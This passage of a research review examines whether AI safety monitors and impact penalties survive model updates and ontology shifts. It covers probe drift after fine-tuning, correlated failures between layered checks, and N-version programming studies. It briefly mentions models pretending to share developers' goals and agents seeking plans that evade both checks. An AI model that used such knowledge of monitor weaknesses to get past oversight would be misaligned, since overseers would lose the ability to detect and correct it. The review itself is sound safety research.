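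Even where two models make nearly equal predictions, a concept may not carry over from one to the other. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) gives an example in which a cable carries messages of a million random bits. One agent is almost certain that the cable works and the output equals the input, while the other is almost certain that the cable is broken and the output is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁰, or one in a quadrillion.

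The two agents are only about 50 bits apart in Kullback-Leibler divergence, which de Blanc used to score his translation maps. Yet the natural latent is the whole message for the first agent and empty for the second. Each latent meets the conditions to within about a billionth of a bit, but the two latents differ by a million bits. An agent could also move from one view to the other quickly. If the sceptical agent compared the output with the input and found that the first 50 bits matched, it would think the cable as likely to work as not. After 70 matches, it would put the odds at about a million to one in favour.

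Commenters disagreed about how serious this was. One argued that sudden changes are normal, since a short paper reporting a decisive experiment can rightly change how scientists divide up a subject. He also suggested that a realistic agent would form separate concepts for "working cable" and "broken cable" and weigh the two hypotheses, instead of deriving one concept from a mixture of the two. Such an agent could define its penalty under both hypotheses in advance, but only if it had thought of both.

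A partial repair uses a different natural latent, which the agent builds by randomly redrawing each variable from the agent's predictions given all the others. An addition to the post proves a limit on how far these latents can differ between two similar models. The limit loosens as the number of variables grows, and the post calls it "mediocre".

Designers could also check a concept against several theories at once. *A Robust Natural Latent Over a Mixed Distribution Is Natural* (2024) considers a weighted average of several models. If a latent variable stays approximately natural whatever the weights are, it is approximately natural in each model separately. For example, designers could check that "temperature of the ice store" remains natural under every physical theory they take seriously. A concept that passes is safer to use in a penalty, though the test can't cover theories the designers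 left out.

### Whether separately trained networks converge

The theorem covers what happens if a concept is natural, but not whether agents tend to learn such concepts. Wentworth and Lorell think they usually do. They point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must already have divided the world into things that words are likely to refer to. Researchers have also found what appear to be human concepts inside neural networks, and have successfully merged separate networks. Wentworth and Lorell add that work by Huh and colleagues (2024) suggests that modern networks largely converge on common internal representations.

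They also argue on theoretical grounds that a system with limited capacity has reason to use a natural latent, because it is the smallest variable that explains how the parts are related. It is also the largest variable that every part reveals, which makes it useful to a system that can't rely on any single input.

The similarity between current networks is encouraging for objectives and penalties that use ordinary concepts, but it may partly reflect shared training data, since these networks learn largely from text, photographs and code that people made. An agent that learned from its own physics experiments might form different concepts. Similarity between two current networks also doesn't show that a much more capable successor would keep their concepts.

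Even a single network may learn one concept as several separate ones. *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (Howe and Wingate, 2026) studies training data that present one concept in several forms, such as the same fact in English and Swahili or the same function in two programming languages. It finds that language models can treat these forms as separate concepts. If an agent's penalty relied on the English form of "delete the customer's records", it might not apply when the agent planned the same deletion in code.

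### Translations that fit anything

Even if a concept has survived, engineers still need to find it in the new model. They might search for a map from the network's internal states to the old concept that fits their tests. But if they allow any map, a good fit is very weak evidence that they have found the concept. Suppose a network has 1,000 possible internal states, and engineers have labelled 20 of them "vase intact" or "vase broken". There are 2⁹⁸⁰ ways to label the rest, and all of them fit the tests.

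*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves a stronger result about maps between neural networks and algorithms. To test whether a network follows a certain algorithm, researchers often translate its internal state into the algorithm's variables, replace one variable with its value from a different input, translate back, and check whether the network's output changes as the algorithm's would. The paper proves that if the translation can be any reversible function, a perfect translation exists between any network and any algorithm for the same task, under five assumptions. The most important is that two different inputs never produce the same internal state. The others are that the possible inputs form a countable set, that every layer can produce every output, that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order, and that it solves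 the task.

In experiments, the method also worked on networks that couldn't do the task, which the proof didn't cover. The researchers used language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Each model read a sentence in which one of two friends gives something to the other, and had to name the recipient. With a flexible enough map, the algorithm perfectly matched untrained models of every size. The largest model started to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map gave a nearly perfect match at every stage of training. Linear maps, which can only rotate or reflect the internal state, came close to a perfect match only once the model was fully trained.

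Wentworth and Lorell's theorem has a similar weakness, because it allows the old concept to be any function of the new latent variable, however complicated. If a network keeps all the information in its input, every concept that depends on the input is a function of its internal state, including concepts the network never uses. The theorem is more informative about models that discard detail, since it shows that natural latents are preserved even then.

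Engineers can restrict the search to simple maps, which makes a good fit harder to get by chance. De Blanc's method restricted its maps in this way by also requiring them to preserve the effects of the agent's actions. But Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that networks encode some concepts in non-linear ways, so a linear search could miss a concept that had survived. They found no principled way to choose between simplicity and accuracy.

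Testing a map on new examples helps, but it isn't enough. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a perfect map will work on unseen inputs, yet the maps in the experiments scored well on held-out examples. Those examples came from the same tasks, whereas an agent with new abilities can create new kinds of situations. If engineers used very flexible maps for both the objective and the penalty, both maps might pass every test even though the network had learned neither concept.

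## Safety monitors inside language models after the model is updated

Engineers who have found a concept inside a network may lose track of it when they train the network further. Some developers of language models already face this problem, because they monitor a model with small classifiers that read its internal activations, and then update the model. These monitors are the tools in use most similar to the separate impact classifier that Naiff and Goel proposed. In 2026, several researchers measured how ordinary updates affect these monitors.

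### How a linear probe works

A language model processes text in a series of layers. After each layer it has a list of numbers, called an activation, for every word or word fragment. In one model with seven billion parameters, the list has 3,584 numbers. A linear probe turns it into a single score,

score = w · h + b,

where h is the activation, w is a list of weights and b is an offset. To train a probe, engineers label a few hundred prompts as, say, harmful or harmless, record the activations, and choose w and b so that harmful prompts tend to score above zero. A frozen probe keeps the same w and b after the model changes.

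Suppose an activation has two numbers, w is (2, −1), and b is −3. A harmful prompt with activation (4, 1) scores 8 − 1 − 3 = 4, and a harmless one with activation (1, 2) scores −3. If an update adds (1, 2) to every activation, the scores stay the same, because 2 × 1 − 2 = 0. If it adds (−3, 0) instead, every score falls by 6. The harmful prompt now scores −2, so the probe no longer flags it, although it still scores higher than the harmless one.

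Researchers usually report a probe's AUC, which is the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. In the example, the AUC is 1 after each update, even though the second update stops the alarm from going off.

### Twelve updates and four monitors

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested frozen probes on two open-weight models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The probes were meant to detect harmful requests, personal information, high-stakes situations, and requests that a model should refuse. The refusal probes used XSTest, a set of prompts in which safe requests contain the same alarming words as unsafe ones. Duan trained each probe on the original model, at six layers and with five samples of the training data, then applied up to twelve updates to each model.

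Five of the updates were forms of quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. The other seven were fine-tuning, or further training on a narrower set of examples. Some taught the models to follow general instructions, some to refuse unsafe requests, and some to remove personal information from text. All seven used LoRA, a method that saves compute by training only a small correction to the model's weights. In three of them Duan merged the correction into the weights, and in one, called QLoRA, the model was already quantized.

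Quantization did little damage to the probes. The AUC fell by 0.05 or more in 1.9% of 840 tests and never fell below 0.70, Duan's threshold for an unusable probe. It fell by at least 0.05 in 43% of tests after fine-tuning with LoRA and in 54% after QLoRA, and about 14% of the probes became unusable in each case. Merging the correction into the model's weights made almost no difference, so the damage came from the change in the weights and not from the way the model ran.

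The damage also depended on what the probe was looking for. The table covers all the updates together.

| Monitored property | Median AUC before | Median change | Fell by 0.05 or more | Ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57.1% | 28.4% |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | 35.9% | 4.3% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21.0% | 4.0% |
| Requests to refuse | 0.993 | −0.005 | 7.9% | 0% |

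A small fall in AUC can mean a larger practical loss, because operators often set a strict threshold to avoid false alarms. With false alarms limited to 1%, the share of harmful requests that the probes caught fell by a median of 10 percentage points. Training a model on a behaviour didn't always damage the matching probe. The refusal probes stayed fairly stable when Duan trained the models to refuse, but training on personal information did the most damage to the personal-information probes.

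### Whether the information is lost or has moved

Duan trained new probes on the updated activations in 42 cases to test whether the models had lost the information. The new probes recovered a median of 98.1% of the lost performance. The updated models therefore still distinguished, for example, text with personal information from text without it, but they encoded the difference in another way.

Duan could also repair the old probes without new labels. The method feeds the same prompts to the old and new models and fits a linear map that brings each new activation close to the old activation for that prompt. The frozen probe then reads the mapped activation. In a further 216 tests, 111 probes needed repair, and the method repaired all of them by a lenient standard, under which a probe passed if it regained half its lost AUC or ended above 0.70. But the personal-information probes, which had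 lost the most, returned to an AUC between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates. When Duan fitted the map to mismatched pairs of prompts, it made the probes worse.

Like de Blanc's φ, the map A translates the new model's states into the old model's terms. De Blanc had to infer his map from the structure of the two models, whereas engineers can show both language models the same text. They still have to know when a probe needs repair, and a stale probe produces no warning. Duan trained a system to predict which probes an update would damage. When engineers could recheck only 30% of the probes, using the system's ranking to choose them caught up to 38 percentage points more of the failures than simpler methods did.

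In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) found a more complete failure, apparently in small networks trained on made-up stories. The probes' performance fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps. A map fitted to about 7,000 pairs of activations, again without labels, restored their performance in all nine cases, including some in which Dingeto had moved probes between networks trained from different random starts. Rotating the activations recovered only about half of the lost performance, and recovering the rest required a map that also stretched or skewed them.

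Sometimes the information disappears. In a separate experiment, Dingeto trained Pythia-160M, a small language model, with an extra objective that made it easy for probes to tell which of 64 chosen words had recently appeared, then dropped that objective and continued ordinary training. The AUC of newly fitted probes fell from about 0.99 to about 0.84 within 250 steps and about 0.80 after 2,000. Probes on a model that had never had the extra objective scored about 0.78. No linear map could have restored the old probes' accuracy, because a linear probe combined with a linear map is still a linear probe, and even the best new ones could not match the earlier scores.

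Training the model to predict the next word apparently did little to keep those 64 words easy to read, just as training an agent on a task alone does little to make it represent what its penalty protects.

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, measured how long unused distinctions and groupings can last. They trained small networks on an artificial grammar in which several expressions have the same meaning, then fine-tuned them on text that used only some of those expressions. The networks soon stopped producing the missing expressions but still treated them as synonyms of the others when reading. The internal representations of the missing expressions drifted away from those of their former synonyms only after orders of magnitude more training. The networks then grouped expressions differently, which is closer to an ontology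 shift than to a change of encoding.

The behaviour changed after a time proportional to 1/η, where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. The old grouping broke down after a time proportional to 1/η². If developers make η ten times smaller, they need ten times as many steps to change the behaviour, but the old grouping lasts a hundred times as many steps. Luo and colleagues saw a similar delay in a network trained on two languages and then fine-tuned on one.

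### Why some probes survive

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) reports a much more encouraging result. Tsatsos trained probes to detect harmful requests on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, then applied them unchanged to two successors of each model, the developer's chat model and a distilled reasoning model. Distillation here meant training the base model on 800,000 examples prepared with a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1.

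In each model, Tsatsos found the direction from the average activation for safe prompts to the average for unsafe ones. Distillation rotated this direction by 30° to 35°, and chat training rotated it by 17° to 34°. Yet the probes' AUC on XSTest changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. On a second set of prompts, which Tsatsos had not used for training, it changed by −0.015 to +0.053.

Some geometry helps to explain this. Suppose the scores for safe and unsafe prompts form two bell curves with equal spread, and their averages are d spreads apart. Then

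AUC = Φ(d/√2),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. If the activations for each class form a round cloud, rotating the safety direction by an angle θ reduces d to d·cos θ. A 35° rotation keeps 82% of the separation, so an AUC of 0.95 falls only to 0.91. The probes on the distilled models kept even more, between 88% and 98%, possibly because part of the rotation was in directions that the probes ignore.

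The same rotation can lower a probe's AUC far more when activations vary more in some directions than in others. In an invented example, the two classes are 2 units apart along the probe's direction, with a spread of 1, and the AUC is 0.92. Activations also vary with the topic of the prompt, in a second direction with a spread of 5. A 20° rotation mixes some of that variation into the score. The class averages are then 2·cos 20° = 1.88 units apart, but the spread grows to √(cos² 20° + 25·sin² 20°) = 1.95, and the AUC falls to 0.75. With a topic spread of 1, the AUC would have fallen only to 0.91.

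This may be why Duan's personal-information probes did so badly. Duan suggests that such narrow features lie in directions where activations vary little, so fine-tuning can displace them more easily than a broad feature such as harmfulness.

The choice of test probably matters too. Tsatsos trained on XSTest, which was also the source of Duan's most stable monitor, so the two studies largely agree where they overlap. The choice of layer seems to matter less. Tsatsos used the layer that worked best on the base model, whereas Duan's figures combine six fixed layers. But Tsatsos got similar results with one fixed layer for each base model and its successors, and Duan found that fine-tuning damaged probes at most layers. The amount of training can't be the whole explanation, because distillation is a heavier intervention than LoRA but damaged the probes less. Tsatsos tested only probes for harmful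 requests, and Duan did not test distillation, so it is unclear how much the monitored property and the kind of update each contribute to the difference in results.

If operators keep a probe's old threshold after a model is updated, false alarms can increase even when the probe's AUC stays stable. At their original threshold, Tsatsos's probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that merely sounded harmful when run on the base models, and 38% to 68% when run on the distilled models.

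Engineers may be able to make probes less sensitive to rotation. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) tests probes that describe each activation by its relation to the activations of fixed example prompts, called anchors. If an update rotates the whole space, the anchors' activations rotate with it, so the angles between activations stay the same. These probes withstood fine-tuning and quantization better than standard ones in two Qwen models. But stretching the space can change the angles, so these probes may still fail under some of the drift that Dingeto found.

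### When only the safeguard goes stale

A frozen probe, like the separate impact classifier, does not adapt when training changes the model's encoding, though the rest of the model does. If ordinary code calculates the task score, a penalty that relies on the probe can therefore fail while the task score still works. The outdated probe would still give different actions different scores, so the penalty would probably penalize the wrong things rather than drop to zero.

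If the task score also came from a frozen probe on the same layer, one update could damage both the score and the monitor. The underlying movement seems largely shared, because a single map for each layer worked for all four monitors in Duan's repair. The damage was much less even, with the same updates causing large drops in 57% of tests for personal information and only 8% for refusal. Two quantities read from the same model therefore don't have to fail together, as in de Blanc's corridor.

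A probe is only a rough stand-in for an impact penalty. It classifies a prompt that the model has received, whereas a penalty compares the predicted results of acting and of doing nothing. This comparison protects the penalty from an update that adds the same amount to every score, because the change cancels out when the agent subtracts one score from the other. But an update that doubles every score also doubles the penalty, as if someone had doubled λ.

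These updates are also milder than an ontology shift. Fine-tuning a model to refuse more requests moves its encoding of harmfulness, but people can still label requests as harmful or harmless and use those labels to train a new probe. But when Armstrong's sorting robot encounters a furred red cube, the designers may not know which label is right, and neither retraining nor realignment can settle that.

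### Whether networks acquire new physical concepts

A closer test of ontology shift would need a network that replaces one account of physics with another. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, looked for signs that a network had developed a physical account at all. They trained a network with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. (R² measures how much of the variation a prediction captures, and 1 is perfect.)

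They then trained it further to predict the force of gravity, and used a program to search for the formula that best fit its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), which does not depend on distance. When the researchers gave a comparison system the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered the correct law. They concluded that the network had learned rules of thumb that worked only for particular tasks.

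The design of the network can change this result. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) gave their networks exact coordinates instead of sorting positions into 7,000 bins, added noise to the inputs during training, and varied how many past positions a network could use. With two positions, the network worked more like Newton, using forces, and a linear probe could read the gravitational force from it with an R² of about 0.999. With 100 positions, it worked more like Kepler, using ellipses. A probe could read the size and shape of the elliptical orbit with an R² of about 0.998, but the R² for force was only about 0.9. The Kepler-like network made better long-range predictions, so a search for accuracy alone would not have led to the concept of force.

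This gives a small example of what a change of physical concepts could do to a penalty. Suppose designers penalise changes to the size of an orbit, and read that size from the Kepler-like network with a linear probe. In the Newton-like network, even a newly fitted probe reads it less accurately, with an R² of about 0.9. But the quantity still has an exact definition in Newton's terms. Half the length of the ellipse is

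a = 1/(2/r − v²/GM),

where r is the planet's distance from the sun, v is its speed, G is the gravitational constant and M is the sun's mass. The penalty can therefore survive if someone knows the formula, though not if they rely on a linear probe. Liu and colleagues trained the two networks separately, so they did not observe one network changing from ellipses to forces.

They also had to know which concepts to look for. The same is true of *JEPA-Anything* (2026), which reports a network trained on positions and velocities without any physical labels. The network's internal frequencies followed Kepler's relation between the size of an orbit and the time it takes, with a fitted exponent of −1.4991 where the law gives −1.5. The researchers found this by comparing the network with a law known for four centuries, and such a comparison would miss a concept nobody had thought of. These networks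 are also small and learned from simulations of known physics, so they are weak evidence of what a far more capable system might discover.

Even when a probe can read a concept, the network may not use it. In *The Objective Decides*, Liao and Cao (2026) trained a network to predict the motion of a pendulum, and a probe could read the pendulum's energy almost perfectly. When they overwrote the energy reading inside the network with the value from a different state, the network's prediction of the next state hardly changed. They also trained a second output on the same features to predict how high the pendulum would swing, which depends on energy, and overwriting the reading did change that output. In a similar network for waves, trained only to predict the next state, a probe could barely read the energy (R² = 0.13).

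A network can predict well without a concept that a safeguard needs. For example, *Prediction Is Not Physics* (2026) reports simulated motion that looked approximately right, although its energy varied 7,500 to 36,000 times as much as in the true trajectories. A penalty on wasted energy would be badly wrong in such a model, even if the objective depended only on where objects ended up.

Designers can train a network on the missing concept directly. Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, trained a model of planetary motion to predict angular momentum (a measure of orbital motion that stays constant) as well as positions. Its position forecasts improved, even though it did not use the angular momentum output to make them. Such training may have to continue as long as the model keeps learning. In Dingeto's word experiment, applying the extra objective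 at every tenth step preserved much of what the model otherwise lost. But designers can train this way only on quantities they already know how to label.

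## How much protection a penalty adds when both layers use one model

A penalty can be worth having even if it sometimes fails. If it failed 10% of the time, at random, it would still prevent 90% of the harm that a bad objective would otherwise cause. It would prevent less if it tended to fail in the same situations as the objective.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give an example with ten safeguards, each of which fails 10% of the time. A disaster happens only if all ten fail at once. If the failures are independent, the chance of disaster is one in ten billion. If they are perfectly correlated, so that all the safeguards fail together or not at all, the chance is 10%, the same as with one safeguard, and the other nine add nothing.

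Nobody could confirm the lower figure by testing, since even ten billion trials would produce only one joint failure on average. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli made a similar point about software at NASA. They argued that when the required reliability is extremely high, experiments can't justify the assumption that separately written programs fail independently.

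### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for making AI safe with seven conditions that might defeat them. Three of the techniques fit easily into the way companies already train language models: learning from human ratings, learning from an AI's ratings, and having a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. By their assessment, all three share five weaknesses:

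- AI capabilities may become extreme or jump suddenly.
- A model may learn early in training to pretend that it shares its developers' goals.
- Narrow training on bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, may make a model misbehave more widely.
- Checking an answer may not be much easier than producing it.
- A model may apply its safety training in dangerous ways in new situations.

Two other techniques avoid most of these weaknesses but cost more. Scientist AI would be a system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals. In iterated amplification, people break hard tasks into parts that weaker AIs can do. Dung and Mai call the cost of making a system safe a "safety tax", and doubt that competing companies would accept a high one. They see more promise in combining debate between AIs with direct changes to a model's internal representations, because in their table these two techniques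 share only the last weakness on the list.

They conclude that relying on the three cheap techniques is risky, and that researchers should often favour a safeguard whose weaknesses the others don't share over a more reliable one that fails when they do. They describe the analysis as exploratory, and some of the ratings are debatable. For example, the table rates iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, while the text says it may be prone to both. The analysis does not include impact penalties among its seven techniques or a change in the AI's concepts among its seven conditions.

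### A common-cause calculation

The same reasoning applies to an objective and a penalty that share a world model. Consider an invented example, with invented numbers, in which an ontology shift affects 5% of the situations an agent meets. The objective fails if it favours a harmful plan, and the penalty fails if it wouldn't stop such a plan. Each fails with probability 0.8 during a shift and 0.02 otherwise. Once we know whether a shift has happened, the two failures are independent.

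| Outcome per 10,000 situations | During a shift | No shift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both fail | 320 | 4 | 324 |
| Only the objective fails | 80 | 186 | 266 |
| Only the penalty fails | 80 | 186 | 266 |
| Neither fails | 20 | 9,124 | 9,144 |

The objective and the penalty each fail in 590 situations, or 5.9% of the time. If the failures were independent overall, both would fail together 0.059 × 0.059 = 0.35% of the time. They fail together 3.2% of the time, about nine times as often. The penalty works in 266 of the 590 situations in which the objective fails, or 45%, but most of those 266 occur when there is no shift. During a shift, the penalty works in only 80 of the 400 situations in which the objective fails.

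Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives the general formula, following work on software by Eckhardt and Lee in 1985. If p_V and p_I are the overall failure rates of the objective and the penalty, then

P(both fail) = p_V · p_I + Cov,

where Cov, the covariance, measures how far the two failure rates rise and fall together from one situation to another. Here it is 0.05 × 0.95 × (0.8 − 0.02)² = 0.0289, which accounts for nearly all the joint failures.

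Assuming that the two failures are independent within a shift makes little difference. If the penalty failed in every shift in which the objective did, joint failures would rise to 4.0%. If the two failures overlapped as little as possible, both would still occur in 60% of shifts, because each occurs in 80%, and joint failures would be 3.0%.

The frequency of shifts matters much more. The penalty would work in 76% of the cases in which the objective failed if shifts affected 1% of situations, but in 22% if they affected half. In tests that included no shifts, the figure would be 98%. This is one way a penalty could pass its tests and fail later, as Yudkowsky feared.

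How the penalty fails also matters. Suppose that the penalty lets a harmful plan through only 20% of the time during a shift, and stops the agent from acting at all 60% of the time. The rate of joint harmful failures then falls to 0.84%, and the penalty prevents harm in 86% of the cases where the objective fails.

Nobody has measured any of these rates for a real agent. A failure rate of 80% would be much too high for a new model that only adds detail, since such a change can preserve attainable utility exactly. It may be about right for a change that removes the concepts that both the task objective and the penalty depend on.

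A less reliable penalty can protect better if its failures are independent of the objective's. If such a penalty failed 30% of the time, five times as often as the one that shares the objective's model, both layers would fail together 0.059 × 0.3 = 1.8% of the time, a little over half the original rate. Designers might hope to make the failures independent by giving the penalty a separately built model.

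### Whether separately built systems fail independently

Software engineers tested a similar hope in the 1980s. In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the answer that most versions give. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two universities to each write a program that decides whether radar reflections justify launching an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the work. Each program had to pass 200 tests, and the researchers then ran them all on a million random cases.

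Six of the programs never failed, and the others were right more than 99% of the time. But two or more failed together in 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently. Roughly half the faults involved more than one program. For example, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases because of limited precision.

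Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and the researchers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The researchers had tested one problem, and had concluded only that combining versions may help less than the theory predicts.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents instead of students. The agents, which used various models, produced 48 working programs in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together in 429 of a million cases, whereas 115 would be expected if they failed independently. Most of the faulty programs made the same mistake. They found the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them, and the two can differ.

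Combining the programs still helped. When Ron and colleagues took a majority vote within every possible group of three, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. The worst program failed 10,469 times, but no group failed more than 419 times. Voting removed the unusual faults but not the common one, because two programs that share a mistake outvote a third that is correct.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) is a broader study, covering 224 programming problems and twelve language models. On ordinary tests, 66% of pairs of programs failed together significantly more often than chance would explain. On unusual inputs, such as the largest values allowed, 72% did. A vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed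 independently. When all five came from the same model, voting achieved only 24% of that gain. Changing the wording of the prompt made almost no difference.

The result for unusual inputs is a bad sign for safeguards, which matter most in unusual situations. But these inputs strained the programs without changing any system's concepts, so the study can't show whether an ontology shift would have the same effect.

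Language models also share mistakes outside programming. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong answers at random. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model had an average correlation of 0.77 over 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

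Newer models may be no more varied than these. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they had different designs and came from different companies. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend using a measure that corrects for agreement expected by chance. They also found that models acting as judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after controlling for accuracy. Such a judge could be too lenient towards an agent built on a similar model.

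The closest evidence to the case of an agent and its penalty comes from *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026), which tested checks on the actions of AI agents. One check was a set of 174 fixed rules that matched patterns in an action's text, and the others were language models acting as judges. Of 560 actions that should have been blocked, 7 got past both the rules and one judge, close to the 8 expected if their misses were independent. For two judges with equal miss rates, 29 got past both, compared with an expected 6.

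Yang expresses such results as a number of independent layers,

n = ln P(both miss) / ln g,

where g is the geometric mean of the two miss rates. Two fully independent checks give n = 2, and two identical ones give n = 1. Pairs of judges were worth about 1.2 to 1.6 layers, and the rules combined with a judge were worth 1.8 to 2.1. By the same formula, the objective and penalty in the constructed model are worth about 1.2 layers.

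This suggests that a different kind of check adds more protection than another model of the same kind. The advantage shrank on a set of cases so hard that every check missed most of them. On those cases, combining the rules with a judge gave a result only about midway between what independent misses and completely overlapping misses would produce. Yang also did not test attackers who adapted to the checks, so an agent that searched for plans that both checks would miss could do more damage than these figures suggest.

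### What each remedy would cost

The table applies the constructed model to several remedies. The objective still fails 5.9% of the time in every row, and the penalty fails 2% of the time when its model is not in a shift.

| Design of the penalty | Assumption | Joint harmful failure | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares the agent's model | Fails in 80% of shifts | 3.2% | None added |
| Has a separate model | The two models shift at unrelated times | 0.35% | A second capable model |
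| Has a separate model | Half of its shifts coincide with the agent's | 1.7% | A second capable model |
| Uses a frozen older model | Misses 53% of harmful plans during a shift | 2.2% | Blindness to new dangers |
| Uses three models, any of which can object | All shift together with the agent's | 2.0% | More false alarms |
| Uses three models and a majority vote | All shift together with the agent's | 3.6% | Three models and less protection |
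| Usually stops the agent when it fails | Fails harmfully in 20% of shifts | 0.84% | Lost work |

The benefit of giving each layer a separate model depends on how often the two models' concepts shift together. Models trained on similar data may acquire the same new concepts at about the same time, and Ghanem notes that buying from different companies doesn't prevent this, because they train on overlapping public data. He suggests measuring how often two systems fail together, comparing this with the rate expected if their failures were independent, and repeating the measurement after every update. In the constructed model, 1,000 situations would contain about 32 joint failures if the layers share a model and 3 or 4 if their models are independent. This difference is large enough to detect, but only if the sample includes shifts as often as they occur in use.

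Designers who use a second model have to build it and then keep it about as capable as the agent's. If it falls behind, it can't foresee everything the agent can. They also need to describe the agent's plans in the second model's terms, and that translation can go wrong in the same ways as any other. Fixed rules about actions avoid these problems, but they cover only the dangers that the people who wrote them thought of. According to Ghanem, such tools are independent but lack coverage.

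A penalty that keeps the agent's old model can miss dangers that only the new model predicts. Suppose the household robot learns some chemistry and finds that mixing two cleaning products removes stains faster. Its new model also predicts a poisonous gas, but the old model has no concept of gases and predicts only a wet floor, so the frozen penalty allows the mixture. If the agent's new knowledge created no new dangers, the frozen penalty would fail only 2% of the time even during shifts, and the joint failure rate would be 0.12%.

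The 53% in the table is the share of dangerous actions that Yang's fixed rules missed in a field they were not written for, so it is only a rough guide to what an outdated world model would miss. In the constructed model, freezing the old model helps as long as it misses fewer than about 80% of the harmful plans that arise during a shift. It would probably miss a growing share, however, because the agent keeps learning and the frozen model does not. Designers could calculate the penalty with both the old and the new model and use the larger result. If the two missed harmful plans independently during a shift, joint failures would fall to 1.7%, but either penalty could stop useful work by mistake.

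When several different models check a plan, the rule for combining them matters as much as their number. If each of three models fails in 80% of shifts, independently of the others, at least two fail in 90% of shifts. A majority vote is then worse than a single model, although it works very well when each model is usually right. If any one model can block a plan, harm occurs only when all three fail, which happens in 51% of shifts. But this rule also causes more false alarms. If each model independently wrongly blocks 5% of harmless plans, the agent loses 14% of them. The evidence on shared errors suggests that combining real models would help less than these figures imply.

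The designers could have the agent stop whenever its safeguards may no longer be reliable. In the constructed model, the agent stops in 3% of situations, and in a fifth of those its objective was sound, so stopping prevents no harm. Engineers have long used this approach. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that runs two programs and turns the signals red if their results differ. On the Airbus A310, two programs control the slats and flaps, and the system disconnects if they disagree by more than a set amount.

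Something has to trigger the stop, such as Armstrong's alarm for ambiguous definitions or a disagreement between two models, though two models that make the same mistake won't trigger it. The agent also needs a safe way to stop. A train can wait at a red signal, and the A310's crew has backup procedures for landing without the system. A car on a motorway has no such option, so its designers would need to provide another controller or a way to pull over before relying on this default.
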